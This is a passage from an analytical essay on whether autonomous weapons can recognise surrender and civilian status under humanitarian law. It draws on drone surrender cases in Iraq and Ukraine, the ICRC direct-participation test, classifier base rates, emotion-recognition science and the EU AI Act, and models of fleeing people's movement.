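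Umbrello and Wood next add friendly foot soldiers to the tank column. The enemy infantry are now even more outmatched, but they are lawful targets again because they can kill the foot soldiers. Umbrello and Wood infer that a person's status depends on what each side can do to the other. They apply this to an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, that passes over a heavily armed company isolated in the hills. The company can't hurt the drone, so the drone should arguably treat the company as hors de combat. It should not do so if it is escorting commandos on the ground. The argument implies that a better protected machine must spare more people.

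The legal basis for treating healthy infantry as hors de combat because they are defenceless is weak. They are not unconscious, wounded or sick, so the argument relies on the phrase "in the power of an adverse Party" and on the ICRC's official commentary, which describes a defenceless adversary as hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms. Armies don't treat everyone who can't hit back as protected, since they regularly use artillery and aircraft against soldiers who have no defence against them.

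Umbrello and Wood answer this objection by saying that the commentary should have used "powerless" instead of "defenceless". They also raise the case of a train carrying tanks towards a distant front, which is a lawful target although it can't yet fight, and concede that they have no direct response to it. They accept that an attacker may target people in a position to harm others, and they do not insist that the infantry in the desert count as hors de combat.

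This last concession undermines the Reaper example. The company in the hills can't shoot down the drone, but it may be able to attack an outpost tomorrow. Few healthy, armed soldiers are powerless against the enemy as a whole. The condition about escape narrows the claim further, because most people who see an armed drone will run, and an attacker could say they were trying to escape.

The claim probably covers only a small group, such as soldiers cut off from the fighting with no way to rejoin it or call for help. It still matters for machine design, because a gesture detector that caught every white flag would miss these people. To identify them, a machine would need information about their circumstances, such as whether they have a radio or whether anyone can repair the bridge between them and the front. Umbrello and Wood conclude that commanders must be able to change a machine's targeting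 rules as the situation changes.

### Who read the signal?

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed aircraft since the Gulf War of 1991, when American battleships used small Pioneer drones to direct their guns. Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, had already been bombarded once when they heard a Pioneer overhead. They waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at it. According to the US Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* (2020), the drone came from the battleship Wisconsin, and the drone's operators called the ship's captain to ask what to do with the men who wanted to surrender.

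Other accounts differ on the details. A US Navy history of the war credits a drone from the battleship Missouri and mentions hundreds of soldiers with white flags. According to the chronology in HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation*, forty soldiers surrendered to the Wisconsin's drone because they thought it was manned. The chronology adds that helicopters with loudspeakers rounded up surrendering troops on the island on 3 March. The Pioneer page leaves little doubt that people on the ship interpreted the signal. It also describes other Iraqis who signalled to drones, "possibly" to surrender, so even human observers were not always sure.

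Surrendering to drones became organised in Ukraine in late 2022. Deccan Herald traces the practice to footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to soldiers of Ukraine's 54th Mechanized Brigade. DroneXL (2023) describes a drone operator near Bakhmut who, in May 2023, sent a Russian soldier alone under bombardment a note, written on ration packaging, telling him to surrender and follow the drone. A Ukrainian scout told Kyiv Post that drones sometimes drop notes promising food and safety. *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) reports that the soldiers surrendered in February 2025 after several days of attacks.

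People controlled these drones and watched their video. In *Nächste Demütigung für Wladimir Putin* (Baumann-Rüster, 2026), an operator described seeing the soldiers' faces, fear and breathing. Operators could also change the mission. In Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine’s 31st Brigade*, a crew ordered to target two soldiers wounded one of them in its first strike and later captured him. An autonomous weapon sent after the same man would have needed an instruction written before launch that allowed it to stop.

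Ground robots came later. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced the first capture of Russian troops by drones and robots without infantry (The Kyiv Independent, *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops*, 2025). Espreso's *3rd Assault Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* adds that the men announced their surrender as a robot approached their wrecked dugout. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), apparently describing the same operation, reports that a robot broadcast a demand to surrender, 17 Russians came out with their hands up, and a drone guided them to waiting Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner.

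In some cases the signal of surrender hardly depended on a camera. In 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що было слышно далеко* (2026), a robot platoon commander describes an operation from the winter of 2026. After five to seven minutes of fire from drones and a robot's machine gun, four or five Russians shouted that they wanted to surrender, and a Ukrainian reconnaissance team was near enough to communicate with them. In Kupiansk, Russian soldiers used a Ukrainian surrender project's chatbot before giving themselves up, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian soldiers surrender near Kupiansk after contacting Ukrainian chatbot* (2026). The Ukrainians therefore had reason to expect a surrender before the men came out, which a drone relying on its own video would not have had.

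The largest case, reported in October 2026, is the Donbas operation with more than 250 prisoners. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that the ground robots carried heavy guns and landed more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, while their operators sat in distant command centres. A Ukrainian video shows soldiers guarding the prisoners. CNN could not verify the video or the claims about the surrender.

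The robots' part in the surrender itself is unclear. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the Ukrainian corps's chief of staff described encircled units that were exhausted and starving, and said that whole units surrendered on their commanders' orders. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Third Army Corps Captures 250+ Russian Troops in Operation Vivaldi* reports that the robots cleared routes and found weak points, which infantry then exploited. Neither account identifies who first received the surrender, but it was most likely a person, since officers gave the orders and Ukrainian infantry were in the area. The operation is good evidence that robots can help bring about a surrender, but not that they can recognise one.

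A person read the surrender signal in every case here where the reports make clear who did. Most of the reports come from the side that took the prisoners, which had reason to publicise its successes. A Ukrainian minister counted over 100 surrenders to drone units that winter, according to UNITED24 Media, but nobody has published a comparable count of people who died trying to surrender to a drone. The rate at which even human operators miss surrender attempts is therefore unknown.

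### Instructions and beacons

Soldiers may not know what a drone can notice, but an army can tell them. *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022) summarises a video on the subject that the Ukrainian army released in December 2022. The soldier should make eye contact with the drone, raise his arms and signal that he is ready to follow. The drone then moves up and down by a few metres and sets off at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs low, it flies home, and the soldier should stay where he is and do the same when the next drone arrives.

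The drone moves up and down to show the soldier that someone has understood him. The Iraqis waving bedsheets in 1991 got no such reply. A fixed sequence would also be easier for software to recognise than an improvised gesture. But soldiers who have never seen the video will do something else, and Article 41 protects them too. Changing drones adds another difficulty for an autonomous system, because the second drone must either have a record of the man's surrender or recognise it again.

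Following a drone across open ground is also dangerous, because a signal that is obvious to the enemy may be equally obvious to the soldier's own side. The Ukrainian chief of staff told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering.

Sparrow discusses a more technical remedy, the surrender beacon. Every military unit would carry a device that sends a signal on a frequency, both agreed internationally, and autonomous weapons would not attack anyone transmitting it. Sparrow finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles. He finds it hard to imagine every infantry unit carrying a beacon, let alone every soldier. He finds it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents would give beacons to their members.

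Beacons would also not prevent perfidy, since a soldier could switch one on to feign surrender. Jamming might block the signal. Commanders who shoot their own men for surrendering would be unlikely to issue beacons.

The most serious objection concerns people without a working beacon. If they can still surrender by raising their hands, machines must still recognise raised hands. To remove that requirement, states would have to agree that the beacon is the only valid way to surrender to an autonomous weapon, which would leave a soldier with a lost beacon or a flat battery no valid way to surrender to one.

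Sparrow thinks it is debatable whether such a rule would be acceptable. In its favour, no rule can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds, and an army that gave its machines beacon receivers might have done all that anyone could ask of it. But the ban on denying quarter counts against the rule, and the wording of Article 41 also makes it hard to defend. A man standing in the open with his hands up is someone whose surrender "should be recognized", with or without a transmitter, so states would have to change the law before they could treat him as a target.

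## Why can civilian status not be read from appearance?

A soldier who surrenders gives a signal that a machine can at least look for, but civilians have no equivalent signal. Civilian status is a legal conclusion based on facts about which organisations a person belongs to, and most of those facts are not visible from the person's body or clothes.

An army camp may have two cooks, one an enlisted soldier and the other an employee of a catering company. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out how the ICRC reads the law. On that reading, the enlisted cook is a lawful target because members of a state's regular forces are not civilians, whatever their job. The caterer is a civilian, and remains one unless the army absorbs him into its ranks or gives him a fighting role. Yet the two men may wear the same apron and do the same work.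 If the enlisted cook leaves the army, he becomes a civilian too, even if he still wears his army boots.

Uniforms usually make soldiers easy to identify, but many armed groups have neither uniforms nor membership records. Under the ICRC guidance, membership in these groups depends on a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. An enemy may attack someone with such a role even between battles. Someone who recruits for the group, raises its money or writes its propaganda remains a civilian.

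### What the law requires in case of doubt

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. A court ruling excerpted by Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, restates the rule. The article covers wars between states, but the ICRC takes the same view of civil wars. Its guidance also extends the presumption to behaviour, so an attacker who doubts whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities must presume that they are not.

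The guidance sets no fixed threshold for doubt. It calls for less certainty than a criminal trial, but as much as an attacker could reasonably achieve given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians. A commander can weigh these factors case by case, but an autonomous weapon needs a threshold, or a rule for setting one, before launch. Software that can only output "fighter" or "civilian" cannot report doubt.

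### When a civilian loses protection

Civilians lose their protection while they participate directly in hostilities. The treaties do not define direct participation, so the ICRC guidance proposes a test with three conditions. An act counts only if it meets all three.

The condition called threshold of harm requires that the act be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. Disrupting an army's communications or clearing mines it has laid meets this condition, but refusing to spy for it does not.

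Direct causation means that the act causes the harm in a single step or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does. A lookout at an ambush meets this condition even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Making ammunition in a factory does not meet it, although an army cannot fight without ammunition.

An act has a belligerent nexus if it is designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. A thief who steals army equipment for his own use weakens the army, but his act has no belligerent nexus.

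This last condition concerns the objective purpose of the act, not the person's private motives, so even a civilian whom an armed group forces to fight can lose protection. The experts whom the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine motives during combat. A machine therefore has to identify the act's purpose but not the person's motive, and the person's movements alone often won't reveal that purpose.

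A civilian loses protection while preparing for a specific hostile act and while travelling to and from it. Protection returns once the person has, for instance, hidden the weapon and gone back to other work. Someone who fights occasionally can lose and regain protection many times, which the guidance calls the "revolving door".

Some lawyers reject the test. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that it gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. So two armies might agree on every fact about a person and still disagree about whether the law allows them to attack him.

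### A farmer, a driver and a man with a shovel

Suppose a farmer is carrying a rifle across a field. If he is guarding his sheep, he keeps his protection, since he is harming nobody. If he is on his way to an ambush, the walk already counts as direct participation in hostilities. If he opens fire on soldiers, he meets the conditions of harm and causation, but not necessarily that of belligerent nexus. For example, if he shoots to stop them looting his house or murdering his family, he is defending himself, and the law still protects him.

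But if the farmer has a lasting combat role in an armed group, the enemy may attack him even when he is carrying only a hoe. The ICRC guidance treats members of armed groups this way partly to avoid encouraging them to operate as "farmers by day and fighters by night".

A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun position in action at the front is almost certainly participating directly in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The lorry is a lawful target on both journeys, so a weapon that attacks ammunition lorries may not need the driver's status to choose its target. The attacker needs it to assess proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The death of the driver going to the port counts as civilian harm in that assessment. A driver who does not know that his vehicle contains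 a remote-controlled bomb also keeps his protection from direct attack.

A man digging beside a road may be planting a bomb for an enemy patrol, which meets all three conditions for direct participation. Building the bomb in a workshop would probably not meet them, although the ICRC's experts disagreed about this. If he is repairing the road, he keeps his protection even if army lorries use it, unless the repair is part of a specific military operation. If he is digging up a mine to open a route for an armed group, that could count as direct participation, but clearing the path to the village well probably would not, because it is not meant to help either side.

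| Person | What a camera could establish | What it could not establish from the video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | That he has a rifle, which way he is walking, whether he fires and in what direction | Whether he has a lasting combat role, and why he is walking that way |
| Driver | The type of vehicle, its route so far, perhaps the loading of crates | What is in closed crates, where they will go next, whether he knows, and whether he is a soldier |
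| Digger | The hole, the tools, an object going into the ground, perhaps a wire | What a wrapped object contains, whom it is meant for, and whom he is working for |

Watching for longer can fill some of these gaps. Drone footage of the lorry reaching a gun position would show where the ammunition was going, and footage of the soldiers breaking into the farmer's house would show why he fired.

Even extensive video is unlikely to show whether the farmer belongs to an armed group or what the driver knows. An attacker has to learn these things from other sources, such as informers, captured documents or intercepted calls. The ICRC's experts noted that troops responding to an attack often have to rely on people's conduct, while planned operations can use intelligence about a person's role. An army could load such intelligence into a weapon, for example as a list of faces. The weapon would then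 only be matching faces to the list, and the people who compiled the list would have decided each person's status.

### Signs that stand in for status

Designers who cannot observe a person's status may use proxies, observable features that tend to accompany it. The most obvious proxy is a weapon. Wood (2026) notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that civilians in failed states and civil wars may need to carry arms. These may be the same arms that fighters carry. Unarmed people can also participate directly in hostilities. The ICRC guidance gives the example of a civilian in a restaurant who uses a mobile phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. A weapon detector would wrongly flag an armed shepherd and miss the civilian in the restaurant.

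Neither age nor sex reliably shows who is a civilian. Even children below the lawful age of recruitment can take a direct part in hostilities and lose their protection from attack. The ICRC's experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building to show attackers where enemy troops were hiding, and another who shielded two fighters with her robe while they shot from behind her. Treating all men of fighting age as fighters would misclassify many more people than treating all women and children as civilians. If a town has 250 such men and 20 of them are fighters, the rule is wrong about the other 230.

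A person's location does not show whether they are taking part directly in the fighting. A civilian who delivers food to fighters during a battle participates only indirectly, while one who flies an armed drone from far away participates directly.

Movement patterns can mislead in the same way. Refugees who crowd a road may hinder an army that needs it, but they keep their protection because they are not trying to help the other side. Villagers who block the same road to let insurgents escape may be taking a direct part in hostilities, though from the air they could look just like the refugees.

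Past conduct does not always settle a person's status either. The guidance says that nobody can reliably predict what a civilian will do from his having fought repeatedly, but also that repeated fighting can, in some circumstances, show that a person has a continuous combat function. A man whom drones have filmed at three ambushes might therefore be a civilian who is protected from attack when he is not fighting, or a member of an armed group who is not protected even then, and the number of ambushes does not show which.

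Combining signs that someone is a fighter helps less than it might seem, because they often have the same cause. A young man outdoors near the front at night with a rifle shows several of these signs, but he may be a villager guarding his home from looters. Fighters can also stop showing a sign once they learn that a weapon relies on it.

### How a 95 per cent accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

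A weapon could still be dangerous even if its classifier overcame most of these problems. Suppose that, in the earlier town of 1,000 people and 20 fighters, the software now correctly identifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians.

| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

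The software flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. A flagged person therefore has only a 28 per cent chance of being a fighter, which leaves doubt on any sensible reading of Article 50. A program that called everyone a civilian would be right about 98 per cent of the town, and so would be more accurate overall than the software.

Only one of the 932 people the software does not flag is a fighter, so a negative result is much better evidence for holding fire than a positive result is for shooting.

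For 95 per cent of the people it flags to be fighters, while still catching 19 of them, the software could wrongly flag only one civilian in the whole town. Its error rate on civilians would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A second test of the same quality could achieve much of this if its errors were independent of the first test's, leaving about 18 fighters and two or three civilians flagged. But errors are rarely independent when both tests look at the same scene, as with the video frames of the running man.

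The result also depends heavily on where the weapon is. Suppose an army uses the same software on a stretch of front line with 980 enemy soldiers and 20 civilians. It would flag 931 soldiers and one civilian, so almost everyone it flagged would be a lawful target. This supports a complaint in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (Wood, 2024) that critics treat reliability as a simple measure.

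### Winter and Wood on whether such weapons can be lawful

Winter (2020) argues in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* that applying the principle requires observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. Observation and recognition correspond roughly to detecting the man with his arms up and recognising his posture. Judgement would cover the harder questions of his intent and status. Winter accepts that machines may already observe and recognise better than people, but considers their judgement significantly more limited, and therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons built with 2020 technology would be unlawful.

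AI models have become much better at interpreting scenes since then, so the conclusion needs fresh evidence. Calling the missing ability "judgement" also leaves out part of the problem. With the armed farmer, the difficulty is often a lack of information, and even the wisest commander could not determine the farmer's status from the same video. Good judgement would mainly help the commander realise that he did not know.

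Nathan Wood, who co-wrote the argument about helpless soldiers in the desert, replies that Winter and other critics misunderstand what the law regulates. He argues that the principle of distinction applies to attacks and the people who carry them out, not to their equipment. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody thinks this makes rifles unlawful. An attacker must decide whether a particular weapon, given its known weaknesses, is acceptable for a particular mission, and Wood expects that in some cases it will not be.

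Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work alongside soldiers. An attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone will probably shoot three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker may be obliged to use the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

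One objection is that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near the target, while the drone selects and shoots them. Wood answers that a machine does not attack anyone in the legal sense. It executes a process that a person started, and that person directed the attack at the command centre. This is disputable, because on Sari's account the duty to verify a target extends to the actual person the weapon selects. The argument also depends on the command centre being a lawful target before the drone has recognised anybody, so it is much less convincing where the only possible targets are individual people.

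A weapon hunting an enemy submarine in the open sea has very little left to establish about civilian status once it has recognised a military submarine. Wood points out that warships have no civilian counterparts that anyone could reasonably mistake for them. The weapon still has to tell enemy submarines from neutral or friendly ones, and the crew might surrender, but those are different problems. If Winter's conclusion covers this weapon, it is too broad, because the task consists almost entirely of the observation and recognition that Winter thinks machines do well. The contrast between objects and people also helps explain proposals to ban only autonomous weapons that target people.

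A man in ordinary clothes buying vegetables in a crowded market may look the same whether or not he is a lawful target. If he has a lasting combat role in an armed group, he can be attacked even there, though the attacker must still consider the harm to everyone around him. If he joined one ambush last month and then went home, the law protects him.

Wood concedes much of what Winter claims. Wood writes that machines will probably be unable in practice to tell fighters from civilians when nobody is fighting, but that people cannot do it either. Heller (2023) also emphasises human error. Distinction then often requires the attacker to hold fire until someone commits a hostile act. Wood accepts that a cautious weapon would miss many people who really are participating, including lookouts and people planting bombs.

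So neither argument would justify sending a weapon into the market to pick out fighters by their appearance. The remaining disagreement is whether a weapon could wait there for a hostile act. Wood suggests that it could check whether a person is armed and whether they are aiming at friendly soldiers or people protected by law. Wood considers both checks largely object recognition and thinks they are unlikely to lead to attacks on anyone the law protects.

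This seems too optimistic. A police officer or stallholder who aims at an armed robber in the market is pointing a gun at a civilian. Under the ICRC guidance, a shoot-out between police and hostage-takers in an ordinary bank robbery is not part of the hostilities, and the same reasoning applies in the market. A weapon following Wood's rule could still attack the officer or the stallholder. The mop problem would also recur, since a market probably contains far more broom handles than rifles.

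Wood's rule is still much safer than relying on appearance, because far fewer civilians aim guns at people than carry them. A designer could narrow the rule further so that the weapon fires only at people shooting at the troops it protects. That would spare the police officer, but not the farmer if those troops were looting his house. However, the weapon would then respond only to incoming fire, somewhat like the Phalanx, and could not identify a fighter who was buying vegetables.

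## Why do frightened people defeat the models that predict them?

If shooting starts in that market, people there will act differently within seconds. A machine trained on shoppers then has to predict how frightened people will behave, and such people probably appear very rarely in its training data.

### What people do under threat

The review *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* concludes that panic, in the sense of over-reaction, is rare in crowds in emergencies, while mutual support is common enough that planners should expect it. In the popular picture, by contrast, people in danger panic and trample one another to get out. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* reports that researchers have debated that picture for about fifty years, and that its critics have drawn on documents, observation and survivors' accounts.

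Many people do run. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* cites running in evacuations of hotels, underground stations and primary schools, and in terrorist attacks and shootings. Some people start running because they see staff or security guards running, and others stop to film. None of this is necessarily panic. Running from gunfire is sensible, and seeing guards run is a fairly good reason to run too.

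The claim that panic is rare depends partly on this definition. If panic means over-reaction, flight from a real danger hardly ever counts, however wild it looks. Survivors may also be reluctant to admit that they pushed past someone, which is one reason to prefer video of real incidents. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a 2026 study of an evacuation drill, suggests that the older picture has lasted because systematic evidence is scarce, since nobody can plan or repeat a disaster, and because media reports show panic and selfishness so often that emergency planners take them for granted.

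In *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (Moussaïd and Trauernicht, 2016), volunteers played a game in which they decided how much risk to take to help others. The emergency version added time and money pressure, but players took as much risk in it as in the normal version. They helped fewer people only because they had less time. In the emergency, cooperative players also became more cooperative and selfish ones more selfish. The players were risking money and not their lives, so the game is weak evidence about how people behave in a fire. If the same effect does occur outside the laboratory, though, an alarm would make some people more likely to help and others less likely, depending on how cooperative they already were.

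A frightened person's behaviour can be purposeful and still make no sense to an observer who doesn't know the purpose. A father, for example, may run back into a smoky station because his daughter is still inside. Mindless panic would be easier to predict, because if everybody ran from the danger, a machine would only need to locate it.

### A number for consistency

Many prediction systems use the rule from Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). When a person has two routes to choose from, the rule becomes:

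P(worse route) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × difference in value))

Suppose the values of the two routes differ by 2. A person with β = 2 takes the worse route about 2 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 0.2 takes it about 40 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 2 will treat the worse route as almost certain to be empty. If a frightened person's choices fit β = 0.2 instead, the robot will be wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

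Fear might lower β by making people choose less carefully, but it hasn't done that to the father. He is choosing very consistently, with the goal of reaching his daughter rather than the exit. Software that scores each route by how quickly it leads outside would still assign him a low β. His case is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a low β shows only that a person's actions fit badly with the values the designers wrote down, not that the person is confused.

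### How flight comes to look like attack

The choice of β can determine whether a machine classifies a frightened man as an attacker. At the checkpoint described earlier, 99 per cent of the people approaching were fleeing and 1 per cent were attacking. Suppose the road forks, with one branch leading to the barrier and the other into a side street. The barrier is the better choice by 2 for an attacker, and the side street is better by 2 for someone fleeing. A man runs towards the barrier, passes another side street and keeps going.

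| Assumed β | Probability of attack after one choice | After two choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is standard. The man's movements are the same in both rows. With the higher β, a fleeing person would almost never pass two escape routes, so the software infers that this man is attacking. But he may have missed the side streets in the smoke, or be running to the soldiers for protection.

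Running away can be just as misleading. A fighter who wants to avoid capture will turn back when he sees rifles, but so may a villager who is afraid of soldiers. If a designer assumes that innocent people have no reason to avoid a checkpoint, the system will treat turning back as strong evidence of guilt.

Other ordinary reactions to danger carry similar risks. Someone who freezes does not obey an order to move, which can look like defiance. Someone filming the scene points a small dark object at the soldiers from eye level. People may also run when they see guards running, so soldiers who rush to their positions could cause the movement that their software then reports as suspicious.

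### Can a machine detect the fear itself?

A designer might try to recognise fear directly from a person's face and lower β whenever it appears, since many people believe that fear, anger, sadness, happiness, disgust and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on this belief. They found that typical studies fail to capture how differently people convey and interpret emotions in real life, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

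A 2021 follow-up examined how famous actors portray emotions. As Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* explains, if scowling had evolved to communicate anger, actors should scowl when playing anger and at no other time. A machine-learning analysis found instead that actors used different facial movements for the same emotion, and that similar faces did not reliably express the same emotion. Actors want the audience to understand them, so people who are really frightened may well vary even more.

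Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, and a co-author defended the opposing view in reply to an earlier newspaper article, in which Barrett had challenged the idea that people interpret facial expressions the same way everywhere. They argued that the article undermined well-supported science and that such disputes belong in journals. Their reply predates the 2019 review, so it does not address that evidence. The two positions are partly compatible. People everywhere could agree that a wide-eyed photograph shows fear even if most frightened people never make that face, but a camera at a checkpoint depends on the faces that frightened people actually make.

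Cameras can see bodies from further away, but crouching or stiffening has many causes besides fear. Even a perfect fear detector could not reliably distinguish attackers from people fleeing, because attackers are often afraid too. If 90 per cent of people fleeing and 60 per cent of attackers showed fear, detecting it in the running man would lower the probability that he is attacking only from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

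### What European law restricts

The European Union's AI Act bans some emotion recognition, partly because of doubts like Barrett's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Act's preamble cites such systems' limited reliability and the risk that they will discriminate. The current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids marketing or using AI to infer people's emotions only in workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

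The Future of Privacy Forum and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* give examples of prohibited and permitted practices. The military exclusion in the last row comes from the Act itself.

| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring employees' or students' emotions from their faces, voices or gestures | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring customers' emotions from their voices in a call centre | Allowed, but high-risk |
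| Detecting pain, or fatigue in a pilot | Not emotion recognition |
| Detecting a gesture or a raised voice without inferring an emotion from it | Not emotion recognition |
| Crowd-control software that does not use biometric data | Outside the ban |
| Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the whole Act |

Providers of high-risk emotion recognition have until 2 December 2027 to meet the EU AI Act's main requirements, after a July 2026 amendment postponed the deadline, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Organisations that use permitted systems must also inform the people exposed to them, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act.

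It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include data about how a person behaves. But the article containing the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban, while the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering both. The European Commission's guidelines do little to settle this, since one of their examples, a system that infers that a student "is furious and about to become violent", combines an emotion with a prediction.

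None of these distinctions matters for a weapon. The AI Act does not restrict armies from building or using one that infers fear or hostile intent from a person's face.

### Detecting panic in a crowd

Other software measures how a whole crowd moves, not individual faces. Researchers have often tested it on the UMN dataset, which has 11 clips filmed at three locations. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) counts 7,740 frames at 30 frames a second, or a little over four minutes. The footage is acted. In each clip people walk around normally, then everyone runs out of view "to simulate panic", as *Detecting Violent and Abnormal Crowd activity using Temporal Analysis* (2016) puts it.

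Scores on these clips are close to perfect. The method in *Real-Time Anomalous Behavior Detection and Localization in Crowded Scenes* (2015) reached an AUC of 99.6 per cent, which is the chance that it scores a random panic frame higher than a random normal one. At least one older method had already done as well. The paper calls the dataset simple because the change from walking to running is so abrupt.

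*Holistic Features For Real-Time Crowd Behaviour Anomaly Detection* (2016) set a harder test, training the software on two of the locations and testing it on the third. The AUC was 86.9 per cent, so the software would rank a normal frame as more abnormal than a panic frame about one time in eight. All three scenes were staged, with the same kind of acting, and came from the same small collection. A real emergency would probably differ much more from the training footage.

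None of these scores measures performance in a real emergency. More varied footage exists, but little of it shows people fleeing. *Generative Models for Novelty Detection* (2019) lists a set of 20 web videos in which escape panic is one of several abnormal events, along with fights and clashes. *Crowd Behavior Analysis* (2015) lists 246 real YouTube clips, but that collection is about violence. It is therefore unknown how much less accurate the software would be with a real crowd in danger than with actors.

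The acted clips also show everybody running at once, the popular picture of panic that disaster researchers dispute. The software in the cross-location test learned only what normal movement looks like and flagged departures from it. Such a detector might raise an alarm when people run for shelter from a sudden downpour. It could easily miss someone who has frozen or is kneeling beside an injured stranger.

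### Letting the forecast widen

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that does not need to recognise fear. The system continually checks how well its model explains what a person is doing. The paper treats β as "model confidence" rather than as a measure of the person's rationality. This suits the father in the station, because the software doesn't have to determine whether he is confused or has information it lacks.

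The system assigns a probability to each of about ten possible values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. In a simplified version with only two values, suppose β = 2 and β = 0.2 start out equally likely, and the person takes the worse of the two routes in the earlier example. The probability that β is 2 drops from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the predicted chance that the person will choose badly again at a similar fork rises from 21 to 38 per cent. After that one bad choice, the person would have to make seven good ones in a row before β = 2 became the more likely value. The real system also gives observations less weight as they age, so one odd movement does not affect its predictions indefinitely.

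A low β spreads the forecast over a wider area. The planning software then rejects any point on the robot's path where it calculates more than a 1 per cent chance of a collision, so the robot gives an unpredictable person more room.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared their method with two versions that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 (hardly any confidence in the model) and the other at 10 (high confidence).

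| Situation | Result of re-estimating β |
|---|---|
| The person walks straight to a destination the drone knows | About the same as both fixed versions |
| The person steps around a coffee spill the drone doesn't know about | The drone kept a greater distance and still arrived sooner |
| The person walks to two known destinations, then to an unknown one | Similar distance, but the drone arrived several seconds sooner |

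The coffee spill is the most relevant case because the person had a good reason for a detour that the drone's model treated as irrational. In that case, the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the one that adapted, so constant caution was not a good substitute for adapting. The researchers also flew a small real drone around a person as a demonstration.

But these were calm people walking across a room. The system assumes that people do not react to the drone, which was true of the recordings. It also assumes that a person either stands still or walks at about one metre a second, though it adjusts that speed using an average of recent measurements. A low β spreads probability more evenly across the movements the designers listed, but it cannot add a movement they left out. Someone who suddenly sprints at five metres a second could move outside even the widest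 forecast before the average catches up.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) made the method much faster in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their software estimates β and the person's destination together, and on a desktop graphics processor it can update its forecast for one person about 125 times a second. They tested it on a real wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, with up to five people walking between destinations that the robot had not been given. With five people, the software still produced 11 forecasts a second.

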